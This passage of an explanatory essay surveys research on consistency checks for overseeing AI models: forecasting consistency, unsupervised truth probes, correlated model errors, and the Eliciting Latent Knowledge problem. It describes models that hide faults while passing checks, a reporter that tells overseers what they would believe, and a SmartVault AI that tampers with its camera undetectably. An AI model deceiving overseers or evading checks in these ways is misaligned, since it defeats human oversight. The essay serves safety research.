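The last figure is high partly because the square root makes this check much stricter than the others. Suppose a model gives A and B a 50% chance each, B given A a 50% chance, and A given B a 60% chance. The two products that should be equal are 0.25 and 0.30, and the square root of their difference is about 0.22, which counts as a strong violation. A negation pair that is also off by ten points, such as 50% and 60%, scores only 0.1. Comparing the two models on the same check is fairer. From GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4, strong negation violations fell from 52.6% to 10.9%, while violations of Bayes' rule fell only from 68.6% to 58.8%. This supports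 the authors' suggestion that more complex checks may keep exposing errors after models have learned to pass the simple ones.

Language models often give different answers to the same question, just as two unassisted reviewers do, so Fluri and colleagues tested whether random variation explained the violations. They reran the paraphrase experiment with one wording repeated four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

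Fluri and colleagues then tried to make the models more consistent by changing the instructions. For negation, the model had to write out the opposite question and then answer both together. GPT-4's strong negation violations dropped from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and its violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. These increases are small in absolute terms, from 13 to 18 questions out of 104 and from 30 to 35 sets out of 51. They call the result a small bit of evidence that improving one kind of consistency does not improve consistency in general. Even if the increases were due to chance, the improvement on negation clearly did not carry over to paraphrase or Bayes' rule. This matters because developers can only train against a limited list of checks.

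The legal experiments used criminal records from a ProPublica investigation into a risk-scoring system used in US courts. For each of 1,560 suspects, Fluri and colleagues wrote ten altered records that were clearly better or worse than the original, for example by changing the number of earlier crimes. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail on each record. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one.

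Those 78 decisions are hard to defend, but the proof that they are errors rests on a principle of justice rather than on probability theory. The principle is that a worse record should never help a suspect. Almost everybody accepts it, so in practice the difference hardly matters here. The difference matters more when people disagree about which considerations should count.

### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

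The formulas for ε have another weakness. The negation formula gives the pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) the same score, since both totals miss 1 by 0.1. But the second error is arguably much worse, because if the 89% is right, the chance of the opposite is 11%, and the model's estimate is 1%.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, replaced the separate formulas with a single measure based on betting. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the presidency, and offers to trade at those prices, a trader can sell it a one-dollar ticket on each party for 60 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. A profit that is guaranteed whatever happens is called arbitrage, and it is possible only if the prices are inconsistent. The measure is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee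 under a standard set of market rules. For a forecast p of an event and q of its opposite, it comes to

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If p + q = 1, the term in brackets is 1 and the profit is zero. V is about 0.01 when (p, q) is (0.5, 0.6), and nearly 0.06 when it is (0.89, 0.01). Paleka and colleagues counted any V of 0.01 or more as a failure. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of negation checks and 56% of paraphrase checks.

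Once the events had happened, consistency could be compared with accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. Correlations for individual checks varied widely. One check based on conditional probabilities reached 0.92, while the negation check, scored with the arbitrage measure, gave 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on questions generated from news articles. These are correlations across forecasters, so they don't show which of a single forecaster's answers to believe.

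Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair a forecaster by replacing its forecasts with those a trader would use to exploit them. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. This agrees with the earlier result for GPT-4, although the method was quite different.

### Measurements on current models

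Newer models pass many of the simple tests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two checks, for outcomes that imply each other and for outcomes that exclude each other. On the English questions in *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone. But they got the direction wrong on about 30% of items where a probability should have moved steadily with a dose.

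In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) looked for harder tests. For example, a model reads a news source's record of past reports and estimates how likely a new claim is to be true. In separate conversations, it estimates the chance that the source is careful, the chance that the claim is true if the source is careful, and the chance that the claim is true if the source is careless. The direct estimate should equal the average of the last two, weighted by how likely each kind of source is. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct estimate and the weighted average differed on average by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Several other models did considerably worse, although nearly all of them passed simple checks such as negation.

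Potash asked some questions in three wordings, which makes it possible to distinguish unstable answers from persistent contradictions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average discrepancy. GLM's discrepancy mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of it, but Gemini's persisted under every wording.

Because Potash's questions had known answers, the experiment also showed which route was closer to the truth. When Gemini's two routes disagreed widely, the indirect one was closer 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer was more accurate on average. So neither route was consistently more accurate, even among language models answering the same questions.

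Forecasters that search the web are still inconsistent. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with a search tool. On negation pairs, the two probabilities typically missed a total of 100% by about 22 percentage points, based on the square root of the paper's average squared error. This is far worse than the result in Potash's experiment, where each question came with all the information needed. A likely reason is that the forecaster searches separately for each question and may find different news.

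Removing a contradiction can make one of the forecasts worse. Yuan and colleagues imagine a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast worse, since that forecast was exactly right.

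In their main experiment, removing every contradiction with the smallest possible changes improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts, without special training, also removed every contradiction but made the score 4% worse. A model they trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast improved the score by 9.3% and removed between 82% and 90% of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. For a company with 19 conflicting verdicts on its pharmacy code, this is an argument for recording each reviewer's reasons as well as her answer, and against settling the conflicts by splitting the difference.

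### The agreement rule as a consistency test

The agreement rule has the same form. Let the input be a pair (x, a), where x is the item and a is the assistance level, and let f(x, a) be the reviewer's verdict with that help. P is the condition that two inputs contain the same item, and Q is the condition that their true answers are the same. Whether a program can release a dangerous combination of drugs does not depend on who helped the reviewer read it, so if J₀(x) and Jₖ(x) differ, at least one is wrong. The tests apply to the reviewer and her help together, as Fluri and colleagues applied them to Leela.

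This supports the rule without assuming anything about the quality of unaided verdicts or giving them special standing. Defenders of the confident unaided verdict think that when the two verdicts conflict, the assisted one must be explained. Under Fluri and colleagues' position, a conflict shows only that one of the two verdicts is wrong, so the reviewer has equal reason to recheck both.

A reviewer can contradict herself without having reasoned badly, because she knows more the second time, whereas someone who contradicts herself about Argentina has the same information when she gives both numbers. Suppose the reviewer calls a hundred changes safe with 90% confidence and is right about ninety. Good help should lead her to reverse the other ten. If she is also right at least nine times out of ten when she reverses herself with 90% confidence, then at least nine-tenths of her reversals must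 correct one of those ten mistakes, so there can be at most 10/0.9, or about 11, of them. In the earlier example, reviewers were confident about 400 outputs without assistance and confidently reversed 19, which is less than 5%, so their confidence may have been justified both times. If they had reversed more than 11%, their confidence would have been too high at one level or the other, and the company would know this without knowing a single correct answer.

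For preferences, Q is only a presumption. If the question is whether the company should prefer readable code to fast code, the true answer is what the reviewer wants, and good advice may properly change that. A conflict is then a reason to ask her what happened, not proof of an error. Many questions mix fact and preference. Two people can agree that a fault will affect one prescription in ten million and still disagree about whether the code is "safe". A company that wants the strict version of the rule should ask something like "can this code approve a dose above the legal limit?" and leave the question of acceptable risk for later.

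The general form also offers tests for work that nobody can judge confidently alone, where the agreement rule does not apply. Renaming the variables in a program doesn't change what it does, so a reviewer with level 3 help should reach the same verdict on both versions. Adding a known fault to a program cannot make it safer, so the reviewer should not rate the faulty version as safer. A tester could also use adversarial search to look for two honest-looking critiques that lead reviewers to opposite verdicts on the same code. At least one of those assisted verdicts must be wrong.

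### Limits of the tests

Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are so rare that random testing will seldom find them, and they expect this problem to get worse as models improve. Their adversarial search examined 50,000 chess positions in each run. An engine can easily evaluate that many, but human reviewers might manage only a thousand outputs in a study. Researchers testing assisted judgment will probably have to run the search on a model of the reviewer and then try the worst cases on people, although the model may respond to critiques differently than people do.

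A test can also be unsound, meaning that P does not hold. For example, two supposed paraphrases may differ in meaning, so different answers to them are fine. Fluri and colleagues checked theirs by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some faulty ones. The risk grows when software generates the tests. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes about 560,000 automatic tests of three language models, based on 36 rules. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a later article from the same group, reports an average failure rate of 18% but notes that the ambiguity of language makes false alarms hard to avoid, so the true rate may be lower. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 50 of their generated question groups for each type of rule and found no faulty ones. That only rules out a fault rate above about 6% for each type, which is not reassuring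 if the violations being measured are equally rare.

The agreement rule can be unsound in the same way. A reviewer working alone may take "safe" to mean that she sees no fault, but with a two-page report she may take it to mean that the tests covered every listed risk. She would then be answering different questions about the same item. Reviewers should therefore see the same written questions at every assistance level, and someone should ask a few of them afterwards how they understood those questions.

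Finally, passing a consistency check does not prove that the answers are correct. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly, even though its forecasts contain no information about the future. More capable models can be consistently wrong too. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers, and varied the wording, the order of the options and other details. Inconsistent answers were wrong far more often than consistent ones, but most answers were consistent, and these included 60% of all the wrong answers. In about three-quarters of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant. The two models were also consistently wrong about the same items roughly 3.5 times as often as they would be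 if their errors were independent, which makes one model less useful for checking the other.

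## Whether passing many consistency checks is evidence of truth

A model that gives the same answer to ten wordings of a question may be wrong all ten times, but rewording is only one way to test an answer. Jan Leike argues in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that people can learn much more by applying many different checks to the same model. He claims that with enough checks, passing all of them becomes a reason to believe the model, whereas Fluri and colleagues claim only that failing a check proves an error.

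### The case for many checks

Leike points out that many techniques for supervising AI can be described as consistency checks on a model's claims, and he lists seven. Suppose the model that wrote the 6,000-line pharmacy change claims that the change is safe.

- Task decomposition: the claim should match the result of having the model judge each part separately and then combining the verdicts.
- Recursive reward modeling: it should fit the model's own critiques and explanations of the code.
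- Cross-examination: the model should give matching answers to differently worded questions, especially in conversations that cannot share information.
- Weak-to-strong generalization: copies of the model that developers trained on human labels should make the same claim.
- Interpretability: the claim should fit what researchers know about the model's inner workings.
- Logic and probability: the model's statements should obey the axioms that it and its users accept.
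- Written principles: the model's behavior should match its own reading of the principles its developers gave it.

An honest model that knows of a fault can answer each question by reporting what it knows, but a model that hides the fault has to work out what each answer would be if the fault didn't exist. It must leave the fault out of its critique, approve the function that contains it, and predict test results that don't reveal it, perhaps in separate conversations where it cannot see its earlier answers. Each new check therefore raises the ability a model needs to lie without being caught, and developers need only enough checks for that requirement to exceed their best model's ability.

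A simple statistical argument also supports treating passed checks as evidence of truth. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are false, and each check exposes 30% of the false ones and never rejects a true one. After one check, about 93% of the remaining answers are true. If the checks miss false answers independently of each other, only 2.8% of the false answers pass ten checks, and 99.7% of the answers that pass are true.

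Leike concedes that a model which passes every check might still be "an incredibly consistent liar". More capable models can maintain more complicated lies, so the checks have to improve as the models do. His proposals are meant for models with up to about 10,000 times the effective training compute of a human-level model, a figure he calls a rough guess, and not for superintelligence.

Honest mistakes are a more serious problem for the argument. A model that sincerely but wrongly believes the pharmacy code is safe gives the same false answer in every conversation, without inventing anything or needing any special ability. So even if the checks make lying impossible, they only ensure that the model reports what it believes. Two methods for finding correct answers without labels show how much more consistency can establish.

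### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the idea that truth has logical properties that few other features inside a language model are likely to share. If so, searching for something with those properties might find the truth. Their method, contrast-consistent search, ignores the model's answers and reads its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It goes like this:

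1. Turn each yes-or-no question q into two statements. For example, x⁺ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ is "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both statements through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the method might just learn to recognise the last word.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns an activation into a number p between 0 and 1. The number is meant to be the probability that the statement is true.

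Nobody tells the probe any correct answers. Training minimises a loss, which for each question is

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, which is true even for a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The second term penalises that probe, because it is zero only if one of the two probabilities is zero. It is also zero for a probe that gives both statements a probability of 0, but the first term penalises that. The two terms are both zero only if one statement gets 1 and the other gets 0. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

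The loss does not determine which side of the trained probe means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the more accurate one, though they describe a way to decide, in principle, without labels.

They tested the method on ten sets of questions with six models that are now very old. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of the test sets, the method's accuracy averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (after correcting for their tendency to favour one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. They also tried putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on that model did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after), which is the result one would hope for from a tool meant to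 detect when a model's answers differ from its internal knowledge.

### A perfect loss for any yes-or-no feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss cannot be the reason for these results. Take any feature h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, however silly, and define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

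The first term of the loss becomes [h(q) − h(q)]², which is zero. The second becomes min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}², which is also zero, because h(q) is either 0 or 1. So the probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h(q).

In an example with four questions, one probe follows the truth and the other answers "Yes" whenever the question begins with "Is".

| Question | True answer | Truth probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | "Is" probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss of each probe |
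|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Are spiders insects? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The "Is" probe gets two of four answers right, no better than chance, but it is perfectly consistent and confident. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and each has a probe with zero loss. Adding questions makes this worse, since each one doubles the number of ways to answer.

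Several of Leike's checks also link the questions to each other. Suppose testers add "Is Paris in Spain?" and a rule that a city cannot be in two countries. This excludes a probe that answers "Yes" for both France and Spain, but one that puts Paris in Spain and not in France still passes. Further rules exclude more combinations of answers, but logic alone cannot establish where Paris is. Testers need at least one answer from another source.

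Farquhar and colleagues also prove a version of this result for probes that are less than certain. If a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for some question, changing these outputs to 0.1 and 0.8 reverses its answer but leaves a slightly corrected, symmetrical form of the loss unchanged. The same change can be made for any set of questions, so for every probe and every choice of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

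These proofs show that the bad probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple probe can represent them. Burns and colleagues could still be right in practice if truth is the feature that training finds most easily, which would have to be tested empirically.

### Which features the probes find

Farquhar and colleagues trained probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probes did well with ordinary prompts. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, had instead learned to tell the two words apart with 100% accuracy.

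Real questions are unlikely to end with "Banana", so the researchers also tried a more realistic test, telling the model that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though the researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the word for her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. In a third experiment, the examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but she gave no opinion on the question itself. Almost half the probes then answered questions about companies as Alice would, while doing relatively well on other subjects.

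Small changes to the prompt affected the results even without a planted distraction. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, telling the model to interpret everything literally made the probes more accurate. People who have the correct answers can choose the better prompt, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows the answers.

The consistency requirement may not have contributed much to the original success. Farquhar and colleagues got answers similar to those from contrast-consistent search by applying principal component analysis to the differences between the paired activations. This standard technique finds the direction in which data vary most and doesn't use the consistency requirement.

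Burns had already argued in 2022 that only a few features of a model are likely to behave like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and the model may also represent what the person checking its answers would believe. Each set of beliefs could be about as consistent as the truth. This prediction about what models contain is plausible, but the experiments with Alice support it only in part.

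*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping the paired activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, so that a prominent distraction has less effect on the probe. This may help against distractions such as "Banana" and "Shed", but the loss still cannot distinguish truth from whatever other features remain.

### Internal coherence maximization

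Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to answer Farquhar and colleagues by adding a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for labels for a whole set of examples D and gives each set of labels the score

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

I(D) counts the logical contradictions between labels. P(D) measures mutual predictability, which is how well a pretrained model can guess each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives each label after seeing the other labelled examples. The weight α usually starts at 50.

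One of their examples has four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Logical consistency requires one true statement in each pair, which leaves four possible labelings. All four are equally consistent, including the one in which lying and cheating are more harmless, but the model's concept of harmlessness favours the one in which honesty and correct code are.

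The search works as follows:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U changes by a negative amount Δ, keep it with probability e^(Δ/T), where T shrinks over time so that the search becomes stricter.

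Developers then fine-tune the model on the labels. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models after this, in percent.

| Task | Coherence labels | Correct labels | Crowdsourced human labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | not reported | 67.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | not reported | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0 | not reported | 65.5 | 53.0 |

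In a fourth task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Without using any labels, the method reached about 80% accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while five human annotators reached 60%. Wen and colleagues note that the human labels were perfectly consistent. The annotators passed the only logical check in the task and still did little better than chance, so the difference came from the model's knowledge.

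Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model that had learned from coherence labels. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. But a reward model did the scoring, so this is not a direct comparison with the truth. When they tested the Sonnet reward models themselves, training on 5,000 human labels gave better results on average than training on 5,000 coherence labels.

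The method fails if the model hasn't learned what people want. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. A pharmacy company with an unusual rule about readable code would have the same problem, because the labels would follow the standard for good code that the model learned instead of the company's.

Logical consistency was also the less important half of the score. Without it, the search more often collapsed into giving every example the same label, but its best results were often just as good. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability for most of their success. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which methods of this kind work when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produced the data. Coherence can spread what a model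 has right to more of its answers, and presumably its misconceptions too.

### Harder tests without labels

Standard test sets may make these methods look better than they are. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on Llama 3.1 models under harder conditions. They replaced internal coherence maximization with a method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about equally accurate. It repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous labels.

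The first experiments added distracting features. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. On a set of political statements, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts, even though the question in the prompt was whether each statement was factually correct.

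They then trained on sequences of computer commands that were all or almost all safe, which is the normal situation for a company looking for rare faults. They measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. Guessing gives 50%, and no method that relied on the unlabelled commands exceeded 75%. A probe trained on easy, labelled comparisons of numbers reached 87% with the larger model, but only 67% with the smaller one.

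Finally, they mixed maths problems with political value judgments that have no correct answer. A good method would assign high confidence to its answers on the maths and low confidence to its answers on the politics, but all the methods assigned roughly equal confidence to both.

Combining several probes, or adding some easy labelled examples, helped in some cases but not reliably. The tests used fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, and Canavan and colleagues did not try more sophisticated consistency properties, so Leike's longer list could do better. Their most worrying point is that a failure may go unnoticed, since people would use these methods precisely where they have no answers to compare with.

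### Checks that share mistakes

The 99.7% figure for ten checks is based on the assumption that they miss different false answers. Suppose instead that 40% of false answers come from misconceptions that affect every check, and that each check catches half of the rest. A single check still exposes 30% of false answers, so trying one check can't distinguish the two situations. But ten checks now let through just over 40% of false answers, and only 95.7% of the surviving answers are true.

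Using a different model for each check may not solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

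A high rate of agreement can simply mean that both models are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of the form

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies and independent errors would show. Their version also uses the probabilities that models give to each option. For plain yes-or-no verdicts, take the earlier case in which unassisted verdicts are wrong 11% of the time, assisted verdicts 10%, and both 8%. They agree on 95% of cases, against an expected 81.2%, so κ is about 0.73. Independent errors would give 0.

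After accounting for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If that continues, a second model will become a less useful check as people depend on it more.

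Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Including weaker models in the vote does not fully explain this, because 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote if their errors were independent.

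*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation may be unavoidable, because two forecasters who rightly give an event a 50% chance will have the same error whatever happens. But if errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces the error variance by only 15%, rather than the 67% for independent errors.

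A second model can still help. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors that a model repeats every time it answers a question. These errors do not become rarer as models grow, and the usual detection methods work poorly on them. But they often differ from one model to another, and adding evidence from a second model's internal activity made them considerably easier to detect.

A company can measure how much its checks overlap by planting a hundred known faults in its code and recording which ones each check misses. If a critique misses 30 faults and a second model catches only five of those, the second model has added little. Running the code on real prescriptions might catch more of them, because the result depends on what the program does and not on a model's assessment of the code.

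## The argument that agreement cannot tell truth from what people would believe

A company can plant a fault in its code only if somebody there understands it, so planted faults don't show how its checks handle faults that no person would recognise even with help. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied such cases for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. They describe one model that answers according to the information it has, and another that answers according to what people would believe. The two give the same answers to every question people can settle, so if both are possible, a company can't find out which one it has by checking the model's answers against people's verdicts.

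### The guarded diamond

In a hypothetical scenario, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system runs it. A part of the system called the predictor works out what the vault's camera will show for each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good.

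Some of those actions protect the diamond. Others let a thief replace it with a fake, or make the camera show a false picture, and the video looks just as good. The predictor could hardly forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft without representing the trick in some way. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting the model to report it. They limit the problem to plain questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

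Developers could add a component, the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions in ordinary language. Christiano and colleagues describe two forms it could take:

- The direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond inside the predictor and puts it into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point (x, y, z) in space, the translator looks for the point with the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack".
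- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

Both reporters answer that the diamond is gone if the theft is visible on camera. If the thief leaves a perfect fake, only the translator gives that answer, and the simulator answers that the diamond is still there.

### Three ways to label the training data

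Christiano and colleagues test their ideas in a game. A builder proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the training would produce a dishonest reporter.

The builder starts by training the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault so clumsily that any tampering is obvious. This excludes labels from people who have been fooled by a trick. It might be enough, since the predictor has already computed what happened, and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. But the human simulator also gets every question in this training set right, so it scores as well as the translator. If a label is wrong, the simulator scores better because it repeats the mistake.

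The builder then looks for labels that a simulator would get wrong. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and labels the result herself. Suppose people could find a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates the observer would get the operator's label wrong, while the translator would get it right.

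The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter misses the operator's trick only if the predictor also fails to recognise it, and then the translator misses it too. After training, however, the vault's AI might use a fact about transistors that no person knows to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. Checking everything a person could think of would not reveal this, so the reporter that simulates the thorough person reports that all is well.

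So the builder gives people AI help to improve their understanding. Christiano and colleagues assume that methods such as recursive reward modeling work as well as anyone could hope, and that the assistants honestly explain what they find. The operator can then carry out and label attacks that no unaided person would understand, including the transistor attack, and a simulator of unaided people gets these wrong.

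The breaker replies that training a model may take fewer resources than bringing people to understand what it learns, even if AI does most of the explaining. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take far more resources to train. If developers can't devote many more resources to an honest system than to an ordinary one, the predictor may contain knowledge that the best-assisted people lack. The final bad reporter therefore answers as well as anyone could with the best human understanding that the available help can produce. It passes every test that people and their assistants can set, and fails only if an attack depends on something beyond that understanding.

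The builder could still argue that people with enough help can learn anything a model can learn through training. Christiano and colleagues think this is possible but don't see how to show it. They also consider having people adopt the predictor's picture of the world, but that picture may contain nothing that people would recognise as a diamond.

### Both reporters under the agreement rule

Christiano and colleagues do not discuss the agreement rule, so applying their argument to it is an inference. Suppose a company trains a reporter on verdicts from people with level 3 help, then compares the reporter's answers with people's verdicts on the jointly confident cases for levels 0 and 3. Assume for now that people are confident only when they are right. In every row of the table, somebody has tampered with the camera.

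| Who can detect the tampering | Level 0 verdict | Level 3 verdict | Direct translator | Human simulator | Jointly confident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at both levels | tampered | tampered | tampered | tampered | Yes |
| Only people with level 3 help | unsure | tampered | tampered | tampered | No |
| Nobody | unsure | unsure | tampered | not tampered | No |

On the jointly confident cases, people at both levels give the true answer. The translator also gives it if the predictor knows it. The simulator does too, because it gives whatever answer people with level 3 help would give. Both reporters have a violation rate of zero when measured against people's verdicts. They differ only in the bottom row, which the rule does not cover. Adding a level 4 would move some cases out of that row, but a simulator of people with level 4 help would get those right as well.

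The assumption about confidence is generous. In the bottom row the picture is clear and the assistants have found nothing, so people at both levels may well be confident that nobody has touched the camera. The case then counts as jointly confident even though both levels are wrong. The simulator agrees with people here and the translator contradicts them, so if 2 of 380 jointly confident cases are like this, the translator has a violation rate of about 0.5% and the simulator still has a rate of zero. A company that picks the reporter with the lower rate will wrongly pick the simulator.

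Unaided people may also be confidently wrong in the middle row. The rule then registers a violation between levels 0 and 3. This is useful to know, but both reporters answer "tampered", so the violation doesn't help the company tell them apart.

A human simulator shares people's errors because training rewarded it for giving their answers, not because it happens to have the same blind spots. This also makes it harder to distinguish from a truthful model than a probe that answers "Yes" whenever a question begins with "Is", since comparing that probe's answers with people's labels would soon reveal its mistakes.

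### Penalties for inconsistent reporters

Since correct labels don't distinguish the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues try penalising features that only the simulator should have. One candidate is complexity, because the simulator needs a model of everything people believe about the world, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But there is no obvious limit to how large and strange a predictor can be. If it represents the world as fields and particles, translating a single word such as "diamond" may be more complicated than simulating a person.

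Another idea is to penalise inconsistency across inputs. The simulator answers each input convincingly on its own, but its answers may be inconsistent with each other. People could show it two almost identical scenes, with tampering that is obvious in one and invisible in the other. If it reports tampering only in the obvious case, it may be simulating people.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a subtler sign. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Some of the vault's action sequences have a harmless-looking feature X, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location. The predictor has learned that X often corrupts the camera. When X is present, it assigns a 49% chance to tampering that makes the diamond look safe and a 1% chance to the vault stopping the robber. People assign each outcome a 1% chance because they don't know what X does.

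The diamond therefore looks safe in about half of the runs with X. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond considers the two explanations equally likely, so the simulator reports tampering in about 25% of all runs and a successful defence in another 25%. It almost never reports both, since one is enough to explain the picture. If the two events were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of runs. The translator reports tampering in 49% of runs, a successful defence in 1%, and both together in about 0.5%, as expected for independent events. People who don't understand X could still notice the simulator's suspicious pattern and penalise it.

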